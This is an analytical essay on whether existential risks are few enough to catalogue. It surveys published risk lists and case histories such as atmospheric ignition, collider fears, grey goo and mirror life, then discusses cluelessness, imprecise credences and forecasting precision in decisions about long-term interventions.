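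Secrecy becomes less plausible as more people make the same discovery. Suppose that each person who spots a danger has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has spoken is 59% if five people have spotted it and about 0.5% if fifty have. Shared professional rules would make silence easier, but a sudden silence can reveal the secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

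Researchers can usually name a type of danger without explaining how to cause it. Lists of existential risks often include engineered pandemics, even though responsible biologists don't publish recipes for them. Secrecy is therefore more likely to hide part of the case for a known danger than to hide a new danger. The private case for biological risk may be stronger than the public one, so a rival argument that seems to match it may actually be weaker. An outsider can give this possibility some weight, but not much, since anybody can claim to have secret evidence.

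Secrecy is an even worse explanation when a critic says that people could make equally good cases for thousands of harmless things, because publishing a few of those cases wouldn't endanger anyone.

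## The risks that have been proposed and what became of them

Writers and scientists have been proposing ways humanity could end for more than two hundred years, so we can check Shulman's claim against their proposals. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces many early ones to fiction. Infertility empties the world in a French novel of 1805, and a plague does so in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* in 1826. In 1863 Samuel Butler warned about autonomous machines, and a character in a Jules Verne novel predicted that an enormous boiler would blow up the Earth. Plagues and machines are on every modern list of risks, but the boiler has been dropped. The first book-length survey outside fiction, Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes*, didn't appear until 1979.

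### What the catalogues contain

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed 23 possibilities. Some would kill everyone suddenly, some would stop progress for good, and others would lead to an advanced civilisation that has lost most of what we value. Four entries are "something unforeseen", and AI, nanotechnology and oppressive world government each appear twice, which leaves 16 different named dangers. Bostrom also mentioned about ten others, such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, but left them out as too unlikely to end humanity.

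In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book with 13 chapters on particular dangers. Shulman mentioned it in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* as a source on candidate risks and the evidence for them. So he had at least one catalogue in mind when he wrote in 2019 that a serious catalogue turns out to be manageable.

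The most systematic search was by Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. Their colleague Seth Baum led a review that began with 178 books and reports. The team found 40 publications that surveyed several global dangers, obtained 22, and added ten annual reports from the World Economic Forum. They sorted the dangers into 34 kinds. Climate change came up in 21 surveys, nuclear war in 18, pandemics in 17 and AI in 11. Four kinds, including the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, each came up in only one survey.

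The team then checked the websites of 19 organisations and held workshops in Oxford and London. The workshop experts removed no dangers and added one, a collapse of the global economic and political system. This is decent evidence that the team had not missed many obvious dangers. The website check is weaker evidence, because the team sorted what it found into the same 34 kinds and so was unlikely to notice a new one.

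Pamlin and Armstrong kept 12 dangers. Each had to have some chance of ending civilisation, and people had to be able to do something about it. They left out gamma-ray bursts because people can do nothing about them.

Three other catalogues complete the comparison. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a table of 11 risks with a probability for each. Turchin's *A map typology of human extinction risks*, from about 2015, has around 100 items. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, has no numbered list but discusses about 14 separate hazards. The fourth column of the comparison table counts the dangers that were not entries in any earlier row, excluding Turchin's list.

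| Catalogue | Entries | What qualifies | New dangers | Entries within a factor of ten of the largest, counting the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | 23, or 16 without repeats and catch-alls | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | | Ranked, but without figures |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | 13 chapters | A disaster costing about 10 million lives or $10 trillion | 4 | No common scale |
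| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 12 | Could end civilisation, and people can act on it | 0 | 1, if AI is at the top of its range |
| Turchin, about 2015 | About 100 | Possible routes to extinction, including hypothetical ones | Not counted | Figures "more or less arbitrary" |
| Ord, 2020 | 11 | Could cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0 | 4 |
| ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025 | About 14 | Causes of extinction discussed in current research | 2 | No figures of its own |

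Leaving Turchin aside, the five lists have 73 entries but cover only about 22 different dangers. Six of these are on all five lists: AI, engineered pandemics, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. The 2008 book added nuclear terrorism, social collapse, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, although Bostrom had already considered and dismissed the last two. The only later additions are mirror life and the gradual brightening of the Sun, which hardly counts because it will take billions of years to make the Earth uninhabitable.

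Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists, as biologists do with two catches of fish from a lake, gives a similar number. Bostrom named 16 dangers and ÓhÉigeartaigh 13, with nine in common, which suggests that people searching in this way could find about 23 (16 × 13 / 9). The true number is probably higher, because the searches were not independent. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Armstrong, Ord and ÓhÉigeartaigh all worked, and Pamlin and Armstrong thank Ord and ÓhÉigeartaigh for their help.

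Turchin had a reason to think the number of risks was much higher. In 2008 he asked a family friend, a geologist, to review a book he was writing about global catastrophes. They discussed a proposal to send instruments to the Earth's core inside a huge blob of molten iron. Ćirković had warned that its channel might let gas escape from the core and ruin the atmosphere. The geologist said that his own institute had designed a cheaper probe, a nuclear reactor that would melt its way down at 1,000 km a month. Turchin wondered how many more such dangers scientists in other fields knew about without recognising them as dangers.

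The probe is not a very good candidate for an existential risk. To reach the core, the channel would have to stay open through about 2,900 km of hot rock under enormous pressure, and nobody had the money to build the machine. Turchin admits that not all of the roughly 100 items on his list are really dangerous. Readers complained that it included fascism and resource depletion, which might contribute to a collapse but would not by themselves kill everyone. Even this very inclusive list is at least ten times shorter than "thousands".

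Few catalogues give probabilities, so it is harder to say how many of the dangers are comparable. Ord puts AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30 each, and a group of other human-made dangers at 1 in 50. Nothing else in the table is above 1 in 1,000. Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI a range from 0 to 10%. Apart from AI, their largest figure is 0.1%, for unknown consequences. Synthetic biology and nanotechnology follow at 0.01% each, and the rest of their estimates are below 0.01%.

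The figures least favourable to Shulman come from an informal survey at a 2008 conference linked to the Bostrom and Ćirković book. The participants' median estimates were highest for AI and nanotechnology weapons, at 5% each, and six of the eight dangers were within a factor of ten of that. But those six include nanotechnology twice, and both "all wars" and "nuclear wars", so removing the overlaps leaves four.

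These numbers are opinions, and they may be unrepresentative because, as Shulman pointed out to GiveWell, people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a study that described the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen as extremely low, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's 1 in 30. If the study is right, there may be no other named risk on Ord's list comparable to AI.

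### One pandemic or several hundred

All these counts depend on how finely the risks are divided. Pamlin and Armstrong rejected 12 well-known candidates, seven of them at least partly because another entry already covered them. For example, they put dangerous physics experiments under "unknown consequences" and solar flares under global system collapse. They could have listed those seven separately and reported 19 risks without doing any more research.

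One could divide engineered pandemics much further, listing them virus by virus. If 300 viruses shared Ord's 1 in 30 estimate equally, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 9,000, and the total would stay the same.

If we split AI, the largest entry, into 100 scenarios of 1 in 1,000 each, nuclear war and climate change look as serious as any of them, because Ord also gives those two risks 1 in 1,000 each. A critic could produce dozens of "comparable" risks this way without finding a new danger. To compare risks fairly, we have to divide them all about equally finely.

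A reasonable rule is to count two dangers separately only if they have different causes and call for different responses. Two modified viruses would usually count as one danger, because laboratories can guard against both by checking who orders DNA, and health services can watch for both in the same way. Natural and engineered pandemics count as two, because checking DNA orders does nothing about a virus that jumps from bats to people. Bostrom's two entries for AI differ mainly in what happens after the AI takes over, so they count as one. His two for nanotechnology remain separate, since better engineering might prevent an accident but would not stop a terrorist.

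This rule builds on the physicists' practice of counting mechanisms but not parameter values by connecting the count to what people would do about the risks, which is the reason for listing them. People could still disagree about how to apply it. They could count every virus separately because each may need its own vaccine, or group almost all risks together because better government might help with them. A useful check is whether a sensible funder who had already paid for work on the existing entries would have to pay for something substantially different to address a proposed new risk.

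Instead of counting entries, we can ask how much of the total risk a few of them account for. In Ord's table, the four largest entries make up about 98% of the sum. Splitting pandemics into 300 viruses doesn't change that share, as long as we add the viruses back together. A critic who thinks the risk is spread across thousands of unrelated dangers disagrees with Ord about this share, not just about how to list the dangers.

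### How much risk is still unlisted

Two of Ord's four largest risk estimates each cover a group of dangers. One is a catch-all for unforeseen human-made risks, which he gives a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, the same as engineered pandemics. Pamlin and Armstrong put unknown consequences at 0.1%, about 1/33 of Ord's figure but still higher than their estimate for any named danger except AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that technologies nobody has developed yet are the greatest direct threat of extinction.

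The main argument for a large catch-all is that newer dangers get higher estimates. Ord gives the natural dangers on the list a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less. He gives 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change, which people began to take seriously in the twentieth century, and far more to the technologies of the near future. Some existential risk researchers extend this pattern and conclude that the worst dangers may not be on anyone's list. They also point out that nearly 40 years passed between the first nuclear weapons and the discovery that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to cause a global famine, so we could be overlooking something that is already possible.

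However, new dangers may look worse than old ones because nobody has examined them yet. In 2002 Bostrom reported that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, or 1 in 5,000 per century. At the time, astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the dangerous ones. They have since tracked about 95% of the asteroids larger than 1 km, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the chance of such an impact in the coming century as 1 in 120,000. The estimated risk fell by a factor of 24 because astronomers tracked the asteroids. If estimates of other risks would fall as much under examination, part of the trend is an illusion, and the figures for AI and engineered pandemics may be too high.

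There are other reasons to doubt that the trend will continue, though none of them makes the catch-all negligible. Some unforeseen dangers will be new versions of listed ones, such as an unexpected way for AI to go wrong. People may also become better at preventing disasters before the most dangerous technologies arrive, which was Ord's main reason for not giving unforeseen risks a higher figure. And it's hard to imagine a technology more consequential than machines that could take control of the future away from us.

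More searching might reveal unforeseen dangers that are already possible, but it would probably not reveal those that depend on future inventions involving physics or biology nobody understands yet. It makes more sense to guard against those by paying for general protection, such as food reserves and governments that can cooperate in an emergency.

A large catch-all does not help the parity argument much. If 1,000 unforeseen dangers shared Ord's 1 in 30 equally, each would have a probability of 1 in 30,000, which is 1/3,000 of his figure for AI. If they shared it unequally, at most about three could reach 1 in 100, a tenth of the figure for AI. So someone can accept that the list is badly incomplete and still think that only a handful of comparable dangers are missing.

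### The fire in the atmosphere

Lists show which dangers people proposed, but to judge the arguments we need to see what happened when people checked some of them. In 1942, while American physicists were planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller calculated that an explosion might set the air on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy that heated the air around them, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

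According to Pamlin and Armstrong, J. Robert Oppenheimer stopped work on the project to have the calculation checked. Very hot air produces energy by fusion but also loses energy as radiation, so the fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. The physicists found that the losses are greater than the gains at every temperature.

Their informal calculations seemed convincing enough within months. The full written version, report LA-602, which Teller helped write, is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first nuclear test. Even then, it ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Countries have since set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, the largest about 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, without igniting the atmosphere, so this risk has been ruled out.

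Bostrom still counts the possibility that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere as the first existential risk that humans created. Such a disaster was physically impossible, but the people deciding whether to test the bomb didn't know that at first. For a short time it was a serious candidate, with a clear mechanism and the backing of one of the world's best physicists. This gives some support to critics who say that a plausible case can be wrong, though this case was unusually easy to check because one calculation could settle it.

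### Black holes on Long Island

Particle colliders raised a similar fear. Bostrom describes three ways a collision might destroy the planet. It might create a tiny black hole that sinks to the centre of the Earth and consumes it from within, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a collision might also start a change that spreads outwards at the speed of light.

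The main reply is still the one Piet Hut and Martin Rees gave in 1983. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years at much higher energies than any machine can reach, without destroying the universe. Before a new collider opened on Long Island in 2000, physicists used such evidence to estimate how likely a disaster could be. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports results ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million.

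These were upper limits rather than best guesses, but the physicist Adrian Kent objected that they were not low enough. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone means 60,000 expected deaths, and even a 1 in 50 million chance means 120. If we use the figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the lower limit still allows an expected loss of 200 million lives. An ethics committee would not normally approve an experiment on the grounds that it would kill no more than 120 people on average.

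Very small limits on a risk also depend on the argument being right. Shulman told GiveWell that extremely low risk estimates often rest on assumptions too strong for the evidence. The cosmic-ray argument had a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Earth usually shoots straight through, while a collider might create something slow enough to stay. Physicists reviewing the larger collider near Geneva in 2008 therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole of the dangerous sort and have survived for billions of years.

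It took about 25 years of occasional work to turn a good general argument into a thorough one. The standard theories now imply no danger from present-day machines, and the colliders on Long Island and near Geneva have run for many years without incident. There is still reason to check any new machine that creates conditions not found in nature. Bostrom keeps physics disasters on his list mainly because physicists discover strange things so often.

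Thirteen of the surveys that Pamlin and Armstrong analysed still included high-energy physics, two more than included AI. The number of surveys that include a danger is therefore a poor guide to how strong the case for it is.

### Machines that eat the world

The engineer Eric Drexler made self-replicating nanomachines famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Bostrom describes them as bacteria-sized robots that could feed on dirt or living things and copy themselves. If they escaped, they might consume all life on Earth, a scenario people call "grey goo".

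Suppose one machine weighs 10<sup>−15</sup> kg, about as much as a bacterium, and all living things together weigh roughly 10<sup>15</sup> kg. To match that mass, the machines would have to multiply by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>, which takes about 100 doublings. At one doubling an hour, this would take just over four days.

But bacteria can double even faster than that, and they have not consumed the biosphere, because they run out of food, other organisms eat them, and their growth produces heat. In 2000 the researcher Robert Freitas calculated that nanomachines would have the heat problem too. If they multiplied slowly enough to avoid obvious warming, they would need about 20 months to consume it, and faster ones would be easier to detect. This makes the four-day figure look unrealistic, though it doesn't prove that anybody could stop them.

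Engineers also found that they could avoid a grey goo accident by design. Bostrom suggested machines that need a chemical not found in nature, or that stop working if they mutate. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a nanotechnology factory would not need free-living replicators. The fear of grey goo had lost much of its force within 18 years, although nobody had shown that such an accident was impossible.

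Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is harder to rule out, since a terrorist would not install the safety features. In 2002 Bostrom ranked it as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, ahead of nuclear war. By 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong gave nanotechnology a 0.01% chance of permanently ending civilisation and wrote mostly about the cheap weapons it could make possible. Ord's table does not list it separately, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives it a single sentence.

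Nanotechnology fell mostly because the technology has not arrived in the 40 years since Drexler's book, rather than because of any calculation or experiment. That is a good reason to work on other dangers first, but it is weaker than the reasons for dismissing the fire in the atmosphere. If someone built a robust artificial replicator tomorrow, nanotechnology would immediately rank high again. Its history is also a reason to be careful with expert rankings, since a leading researcher's top candidate became a minor one in about 20 years.

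### Mirror life

Mirror life is the best test of whether serious new candidates for existential risk still appear. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules in the opposite form.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. As ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises their argument, immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might grow inside people, animals and plants without triggering their usual defences. The organisms and viruses that normally limit bacteria would also have trouble attacking it. It could spread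 through soil and water as an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a great many species at once.

One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that ordinary bacteria can live on them. A mirror bacterium that got its energy from sunlight would need even less food. This part of the case rests on experiments with normal bacteria and individual mirror molecules. Nobody can safely test the whole argument by releasing a mirror organism, so its credibility depends on how well specialists in immunology and ecology think the evidence supports it.

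*Wired* magazine had already published an article in 2010 about how mirror cells might transform science or kill everyone. But none of the catalogues from 2002 to 2020 gave mirror life its own entry, and a thorough analysis came only 14 years after the article. Most of the people who did that analysis were biologists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. Turchin's suspicion that scientists in other fields know of dangers missing from the lists was correct in at least this case.

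Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should stop. Mirror molecules are useful on their own, for instance as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, so few people want to ban all work on them. The 2024 group thought a complete mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so the two years since then provide little evidence about whether the danger is real. In late 2026 it remains a plausible existential risk, with no agreed estimate of its probability.

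This risk deserves a separate entry under the rule about causes and responses, although someone could argue that Ord's "engineered pandemics" and Pamlin and Armstrong's "synthetic biology" already cover it. Quarantine works against a disease that people catch from one another, but not against a bacterium that lives in the soil and infects crops. The best protection is never to make the bacterium, which may be feasible because only a few laboratories have the necessary skills and they can agree to stop.

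Mirror life shows that the lists were incomplete, which Shulman never denied. It also shows how much work a comparable case can take. The warning about it came with a technical report of about 300 pages, and specialists in several fields had to check whether each step was plausible. A critic who says that anyone could make such a case for thousands of other dangers is claiming that the work is easy.

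## Weighing known considerations for and against one intervention

The public warning about mirror bacteria could persuade laboratories never to make them, but it could also give the idea to someone who wants to start a plague. Even one action against one danger has reasons for and against it. MacAskill had decisions like this in mind when he wrote in 2019 that thousands of considerations count for and against any action.

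### Reasons with a mirror image and reasons without one

Many of the thousands of considerations can be set aside because they are cases of simple cluelessness, like the incidental effects of helping an old lady across the road. For each one, an equal and opposite effect is just as likely, so the two cancel in expectation.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. Greaves says that it arises between two actions when three conditions hold:

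1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first action would tend to be substantially better.
2. We have some reasons to think that those of the second would tend to be substantially better.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. The standard calculation counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may later have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other families have. There are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, and the effect of changing the population could be larger than the benefit to the child.

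That is a single consideration, so complex cluelessness doesn't require thousands. It requires only one large effect whose direction people can't agree on.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, suggests separating effects that occur under many different conditions from those that depend on a long series of coincidences. Flicking a switch lights a lamp in almost any weather, no matter who is in the room. But if helping an old lady leads two strangers to meet and have a son, he exists only because countless other details of that day were also just right. Friederich thinks we can usually ignore effects of the second kind, such as the chance that a bed net saves a child who becomes a brutal military leader. Effects of the first kind deserve attention, and researchers can study them. The charity evaluator GiveWell checked whether bed nets make mosquitoes resistant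 to insecticide, distort local markets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefit.

As for population, Friederich points out that people have predicted ecological collapse for decades. In that time, life expectancy has risen, child mortality has fallen, and no catastrophe on the predicted scale has happened. This is a good answer to the claim that saving lives in poor countries leads to famine, but a weaker one to Greaves, who also considers much longer-term effects.

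*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the line between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Friederich himself notices that the two sides of Greaves's street example don't match perfectly, since helping the old lady makes you more likely to befriend her or fall in love with her son. He therefore asks only whether we have any reason to expect substantially better consequences from one action than from the other. That seems sensible, because a slightly higher chance of a friendship is no evidence about whether the next thousand years will go well.

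### Spraying particles into the stratosphere

Griffes's example in the 2019 thread was a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to pay for public research on it. Friederich describes how the research is supposed to help. Scientists learn whether the method is feasible, policymakers hear that it is an option, somebody draws up a plan, and aircraft or balloons release the particles. The particles then reflect some sunlight, making the air cooler than it would have been.

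Griffes and Friederich mention several ways this could go well or badly, and a few other worries come up regularly in debates about the technology, making nine considerations in all.

| What the outcome depends on | Reasons for the research | Reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| What the particles do to the climate | Lower temperatures; early discovery of a serious flaw | Changes in rainfall; damage to the ozone layer |
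| How governments react | | Weaker efforts to cut emissions |
| Who controls the spraying | A treaty on its use | A reckless government acts alone; countries fight over the temperature |
| Whether the spraying continues | | A sudden stop, followed by rapid warming |

Two considerations are distinct if learning the truth about one would leave us just as unsure about the other. A treaty that countries obeyed would make both a reckless government and a conflict less likely, so the three entries in their row depend largely on the same thing. The nine considerations reduce to about four questions, and even these overlap, since a war could suddenly stop the spraying.

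A critic could easily make the list longer. SciTechDaily's *Why "Dimming the Sun" Might Be the Most Dangerous Climate Fix Yet* (2025) reports on Columbia University research that found the side effects depend on what material people release, where and when. Six latitudes, four seasons and five materials would give 120 separate forecasts of rainfall. Some of these would be real scientific problems. For example, Ocean Visions notes that nobody yet knows how a scheme limited to the Arctic would affect rain in the tropics. But a government would choose only one scheme, and the forecasts would come from similar climate models, so many would be wrong for the same reasons.

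Shulman therefore seems to be right about the length of this list. But the donor could understand all nine considerations and still not know whether to pay for the research. If governments cut emissions less because they expect the particles to protect them, the research could make the planet hotter. Friederich adds that even small outdoor trials might weaken the will to cut emissions, which makes this effect hard to test safely.

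The same thing happens with the much bigger question of whether preventing human extinction does more good than harm in the long run. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, a forum post, argues that nobody has a justified view on this. It lists 15 factors that matter, including whether humanity will stop factory farming, whether computers could be conscious and whether another civilisation would eventually take our place. Three of the entries are reminders to think about unknown factors, how the factors interact and how to weigh them. The remaining 12 are far fewer than thousands, but they may be enough to show how hard the question is, which is the list's purpose.

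### When the number of considerations matters

Suppose an action has a known benefit of 10. There are also 1,000 independent considerations, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. Their total will typically be about 32 in one direction or the other, since 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. By the usual normal approximation, they outweigh the benefit and make the action harmful about 38% of the time. But the expected value of the action is

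10 + 1,000 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1) = 10.

With 100,000 considerations, the action would turn out harmful about 49% of the time, but its expected value would still be 10. A person who goes by expected value should therefore act in both cases. Having many considerations makes the outcome hard to predict without necessarily making it unclear what to do.

Considerations are also rarely all the same size. Suppose instead that the largest has size 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. The variance of their total, which measures how widely it can vary, is the sum of the squares of these sizes. This is about 1.64, and the ten largest considerations contribute about 1.55 of it, or 94%. Even if all 1,000 turned out to be harmful, they would add up to only about 7.5, which is less than the benefit.

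If each of the 1,000 considerations were ten times as large, so that the largest equaled the benefit, together they could easily reverse the result. But working out whether each of the ten largest counts for or against the intervention would remove most of the uncertainty, because the other 990 would typically change the total by about 3.

Nobody has measured which pattern is more common in real decisions. With the particles, the effect on emissions surely matters far more than the pollution from the aircraft, so the second pattern looks more realistic. If it is typical, Shulman's advice to search for the main considerations is good even when the complete list is very long.

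The number of considerations matters more if they aren't perfectly balanced. If each of the 1,000 equal considerations had a 50.5% chance of being harmful, each would subtract 0.01 on average, and together they would cancel the whole benefit of 10. Ten considerations with the same imbalance would subtract only 0.1. Such an imbalance could exist if people tend to overlook the harm their own plans do. But we could investigate that tendency by looking at how similar plans turned out, which is much easier than studying 1,000 considerations one by one.

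It also matters if we can't say exactly how likely each consideration is to be harmful. Suppose we can only say that each probability is between 49% and 51%. With 1,000 considerations, the expected value of the action then lies anywhere from −10 to 30, so we can't tell whether to act. With ten, it lies between 9.8 and 10.2, so we clearly should. The wide range does assume that all 1,000 probabilities could be off in the same direction. Still, a large number of considerations can cause real cluelessness if our credences are imprecise, so it matters whether they should be imprecise.

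### Jane's job offer

MacAskill explained his worry with an imaginary job-seeker called Jane, who is deciding whether to join the AI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She is confident that speeding up AI would be bad, but she doesn't know whether taking the job would speed it up or slow it down. MacAskill represents her imprecise credence by the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

Let p be the probability that taking the job speeds up AI. Suppose that speeding it up would do 100 units of harm and slowing it down would do 100 units of good. The expected value of taking the job is

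100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 100 − 200p.

This is +20 if p is 0.4 and −20 if p is 0.6. Jane has only one consideration to weigh, not thousands, and she still can't tell whether the job would do good.

MacAskill combined Jane's interval with a Liberal rule, which permits any action that is best according to at least one probability in the interval. She may therefore take the job or turn it down. He thought this rule would let a longtermist do almost anything that was a serious option.

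Greaves also considers a Restrictive rule, which permits an action only if no alternative is better according to any of the probabilities, so Jane would be wrong whatever she did. A third rule says that it is indeterminate whether she may take the job. Greaves finds this rule the most promising because it might explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable, whereas the Liberal rule makes Jane's position look like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good piles of hay, where most people would just pick one.

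Jane's situation differs from the donkey's, though. If we add a carrot to one pile, the donkey should choose that pile. Suppose DeepMind offers to make a donation worth 5 units of good if Jane accepts the job. If her credence were exactly 0.5, she should accept. But her credence is an interval, so the value of the job now ranges from −15 to 25, and the Liberal rule still permits either choice.

MacAskill also looked for a rule that would let people act on short-term benefits. He suggested that one action is better than another if it does more expected good during some period according to every probability in the set, and there is no period for which the reverse is true. Under this rule we should buy malaria nets, because they do good in the next few decades according to every probability, and the probabilities differ on whether they do good after that. MacAskill admitted that the rule would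 be hard to justify, although he thought it matched how people think. One problem is that it would recommend an action for the sake of a small immediate benefit even if the action's later effects ranged from very slightly good to catastrophic.

Shulman objected that Jane's interval was "awfully (in)convenient", because no other interval of that length averages 0.5 and makes the job worth exactly nothing. If it ran from 0.35 to 0.55, the average would be 0.45 and the job would be worth +10. This is a fair comment on the example, but a defender of imprecise credences would say that Jane shouldn't take an average. On the Liberal rule, the new interval changes nothing, because the job is still worth −10 at one end.

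Shulman's main objection to imprecise credences was that replacing a number with a range throws away information, especially when a question has several parts. Suppose Jane starts at even odds that the job would slow AI down, then finds three independent pieces of evidence, each 1.5 times as likely if it would as if it wouldn't. Together they raise the odds to about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. If she dismisses each piece as too weak to move her from "about even", she will stay at 50%. Shulman cited a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who has data on what forecasters lose by being vague.

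### What forecasters lose by rounding

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament the American intelligence services paid for. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues gave each forecast a Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

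They then rounded the forecasts and scored them again. With three categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%, the middle of the top category. This imitates an analyst who says only that confidence is low, moderate or high. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
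| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters the most. An hour of training in probability helped people make finer distinctions, but education and numeracy had little effect once Friedman and colleagues controlled for forecasting skill. Even for forecasts between 43% and 56%, rounding made the median score about 1% worse, so people evidently know something when they say 45% rather than 55%.

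These results are good evidence that people's hunches carry more information than a few broad categories can express, but they are less useful for deciding what Jane should do. On the average question, forecasters as a whole could use about 6.1 categories, each about 16 percentage points wide. The average superforecaster could use 11.3, each about 9 points wide. These estimates are cautious because Friedman and colleagues counted a loss only when it was statistically clear. But they don't show that anyone can tell 50% from 50.5%, the difference that cancelled a benefit of 10 in the earlier example.

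The evidence on whether precision helps in forecasting very unlikely events is mixed. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that it helped especially with rare events. This was clearly true for superforecasters, because rounding their forecasts below 14% made their median score 32% worse. But rounding such forecasts made the median score for forecasters as a whole very slightly better, so the usefulness of a precise small probability depends a great deal on who gives it.

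A defender of imprecise credences can also say that the study didn't test them, because Friedman and colleagues replaced one number with a cruder one, while Jane declines to give a single number. Nobody can calculate the Brier score of an interval. But Jane still has to choose, and a forecaster who refused to use information they had would probably choose worse.

### From 76 days to the far future

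The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer forecasts in their data, but they warn that these results are not evidence about forecasts over several years. The forecasters also found out whether they were right and could learn from it, but nobody will ever score Jane's prediction about the next thousand years.

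Part of Jane's decision is closer to what the forecasters did. She could estimate whether DeepMind would otherwise hire someone just as good, and whether laboratories with larger safety teams release their products sooner. We would know the answers within a few years, and Shulman has good reason to want precise numbers for them. But Jane also assumes that faster AI makes the far future worse, and the tournament gives us no idea how accurate people are about that.

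The forum post on evolution argues that we have no reason to trust our intuitions about the far future, because nobody died from misjudging it and so evolution never favoured people who judged it correctly. But evolution didn't favour people who could predict North Korean nuclear tests either, and the forecasters were still good at it, so general reasoning can apparently carry over to new subjects. The lack of feedback is a more convincing reason for doubt, since the forecasters had plenty of feedback and longtermists have almost none.

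Suppose Jane settles on a probability of 49% and takes the job, but the figure is pure noise. She has then chosen at random, which the Liberal rule already allowed, so the noise matters less than one might expect. But a donor who stops funding malaria nets because of an equally worthless figure loses a real benefit. So the more certain the alternative's benefit, the more evidence we should want before relying on a small difference between two probabilities.

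### Friederich on plans that backfire

Greaves has suggested that people who worry about the unpredictable long-term effects of charity should choose projects that aim at the long term from the start. Friederich argues that this will not resolve complex cluelessness and may make it worse. We can influence the world a hundred years from now only by starting a chain of events and hoping it leads where we want, and each event in the chain also has other effects.

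He gives several examples besides the reflective particles. Countries that reduce their nuclear weapons may lose the ability to retaliate, which makes an enemy more tempted to strike first. Scientists who make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics may let one escape, or help somebody build a weapon. A company that tries to stay ahead of less careful rivals in AI may lead everyone to build it before anybody knows how to make it safe. Even drawing attention to a neglected danger could give a malicious person ideas.

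Friederich accepts that long-term projects may still be worthwhile. Humanity may be facing unusually high risks now, or AI may soon fix the values that govern civilisation for millions of years. If so, the stakes are large enough to make a focus on the long term defensible. He denies only that such a focus is a way to escape cluelessness.

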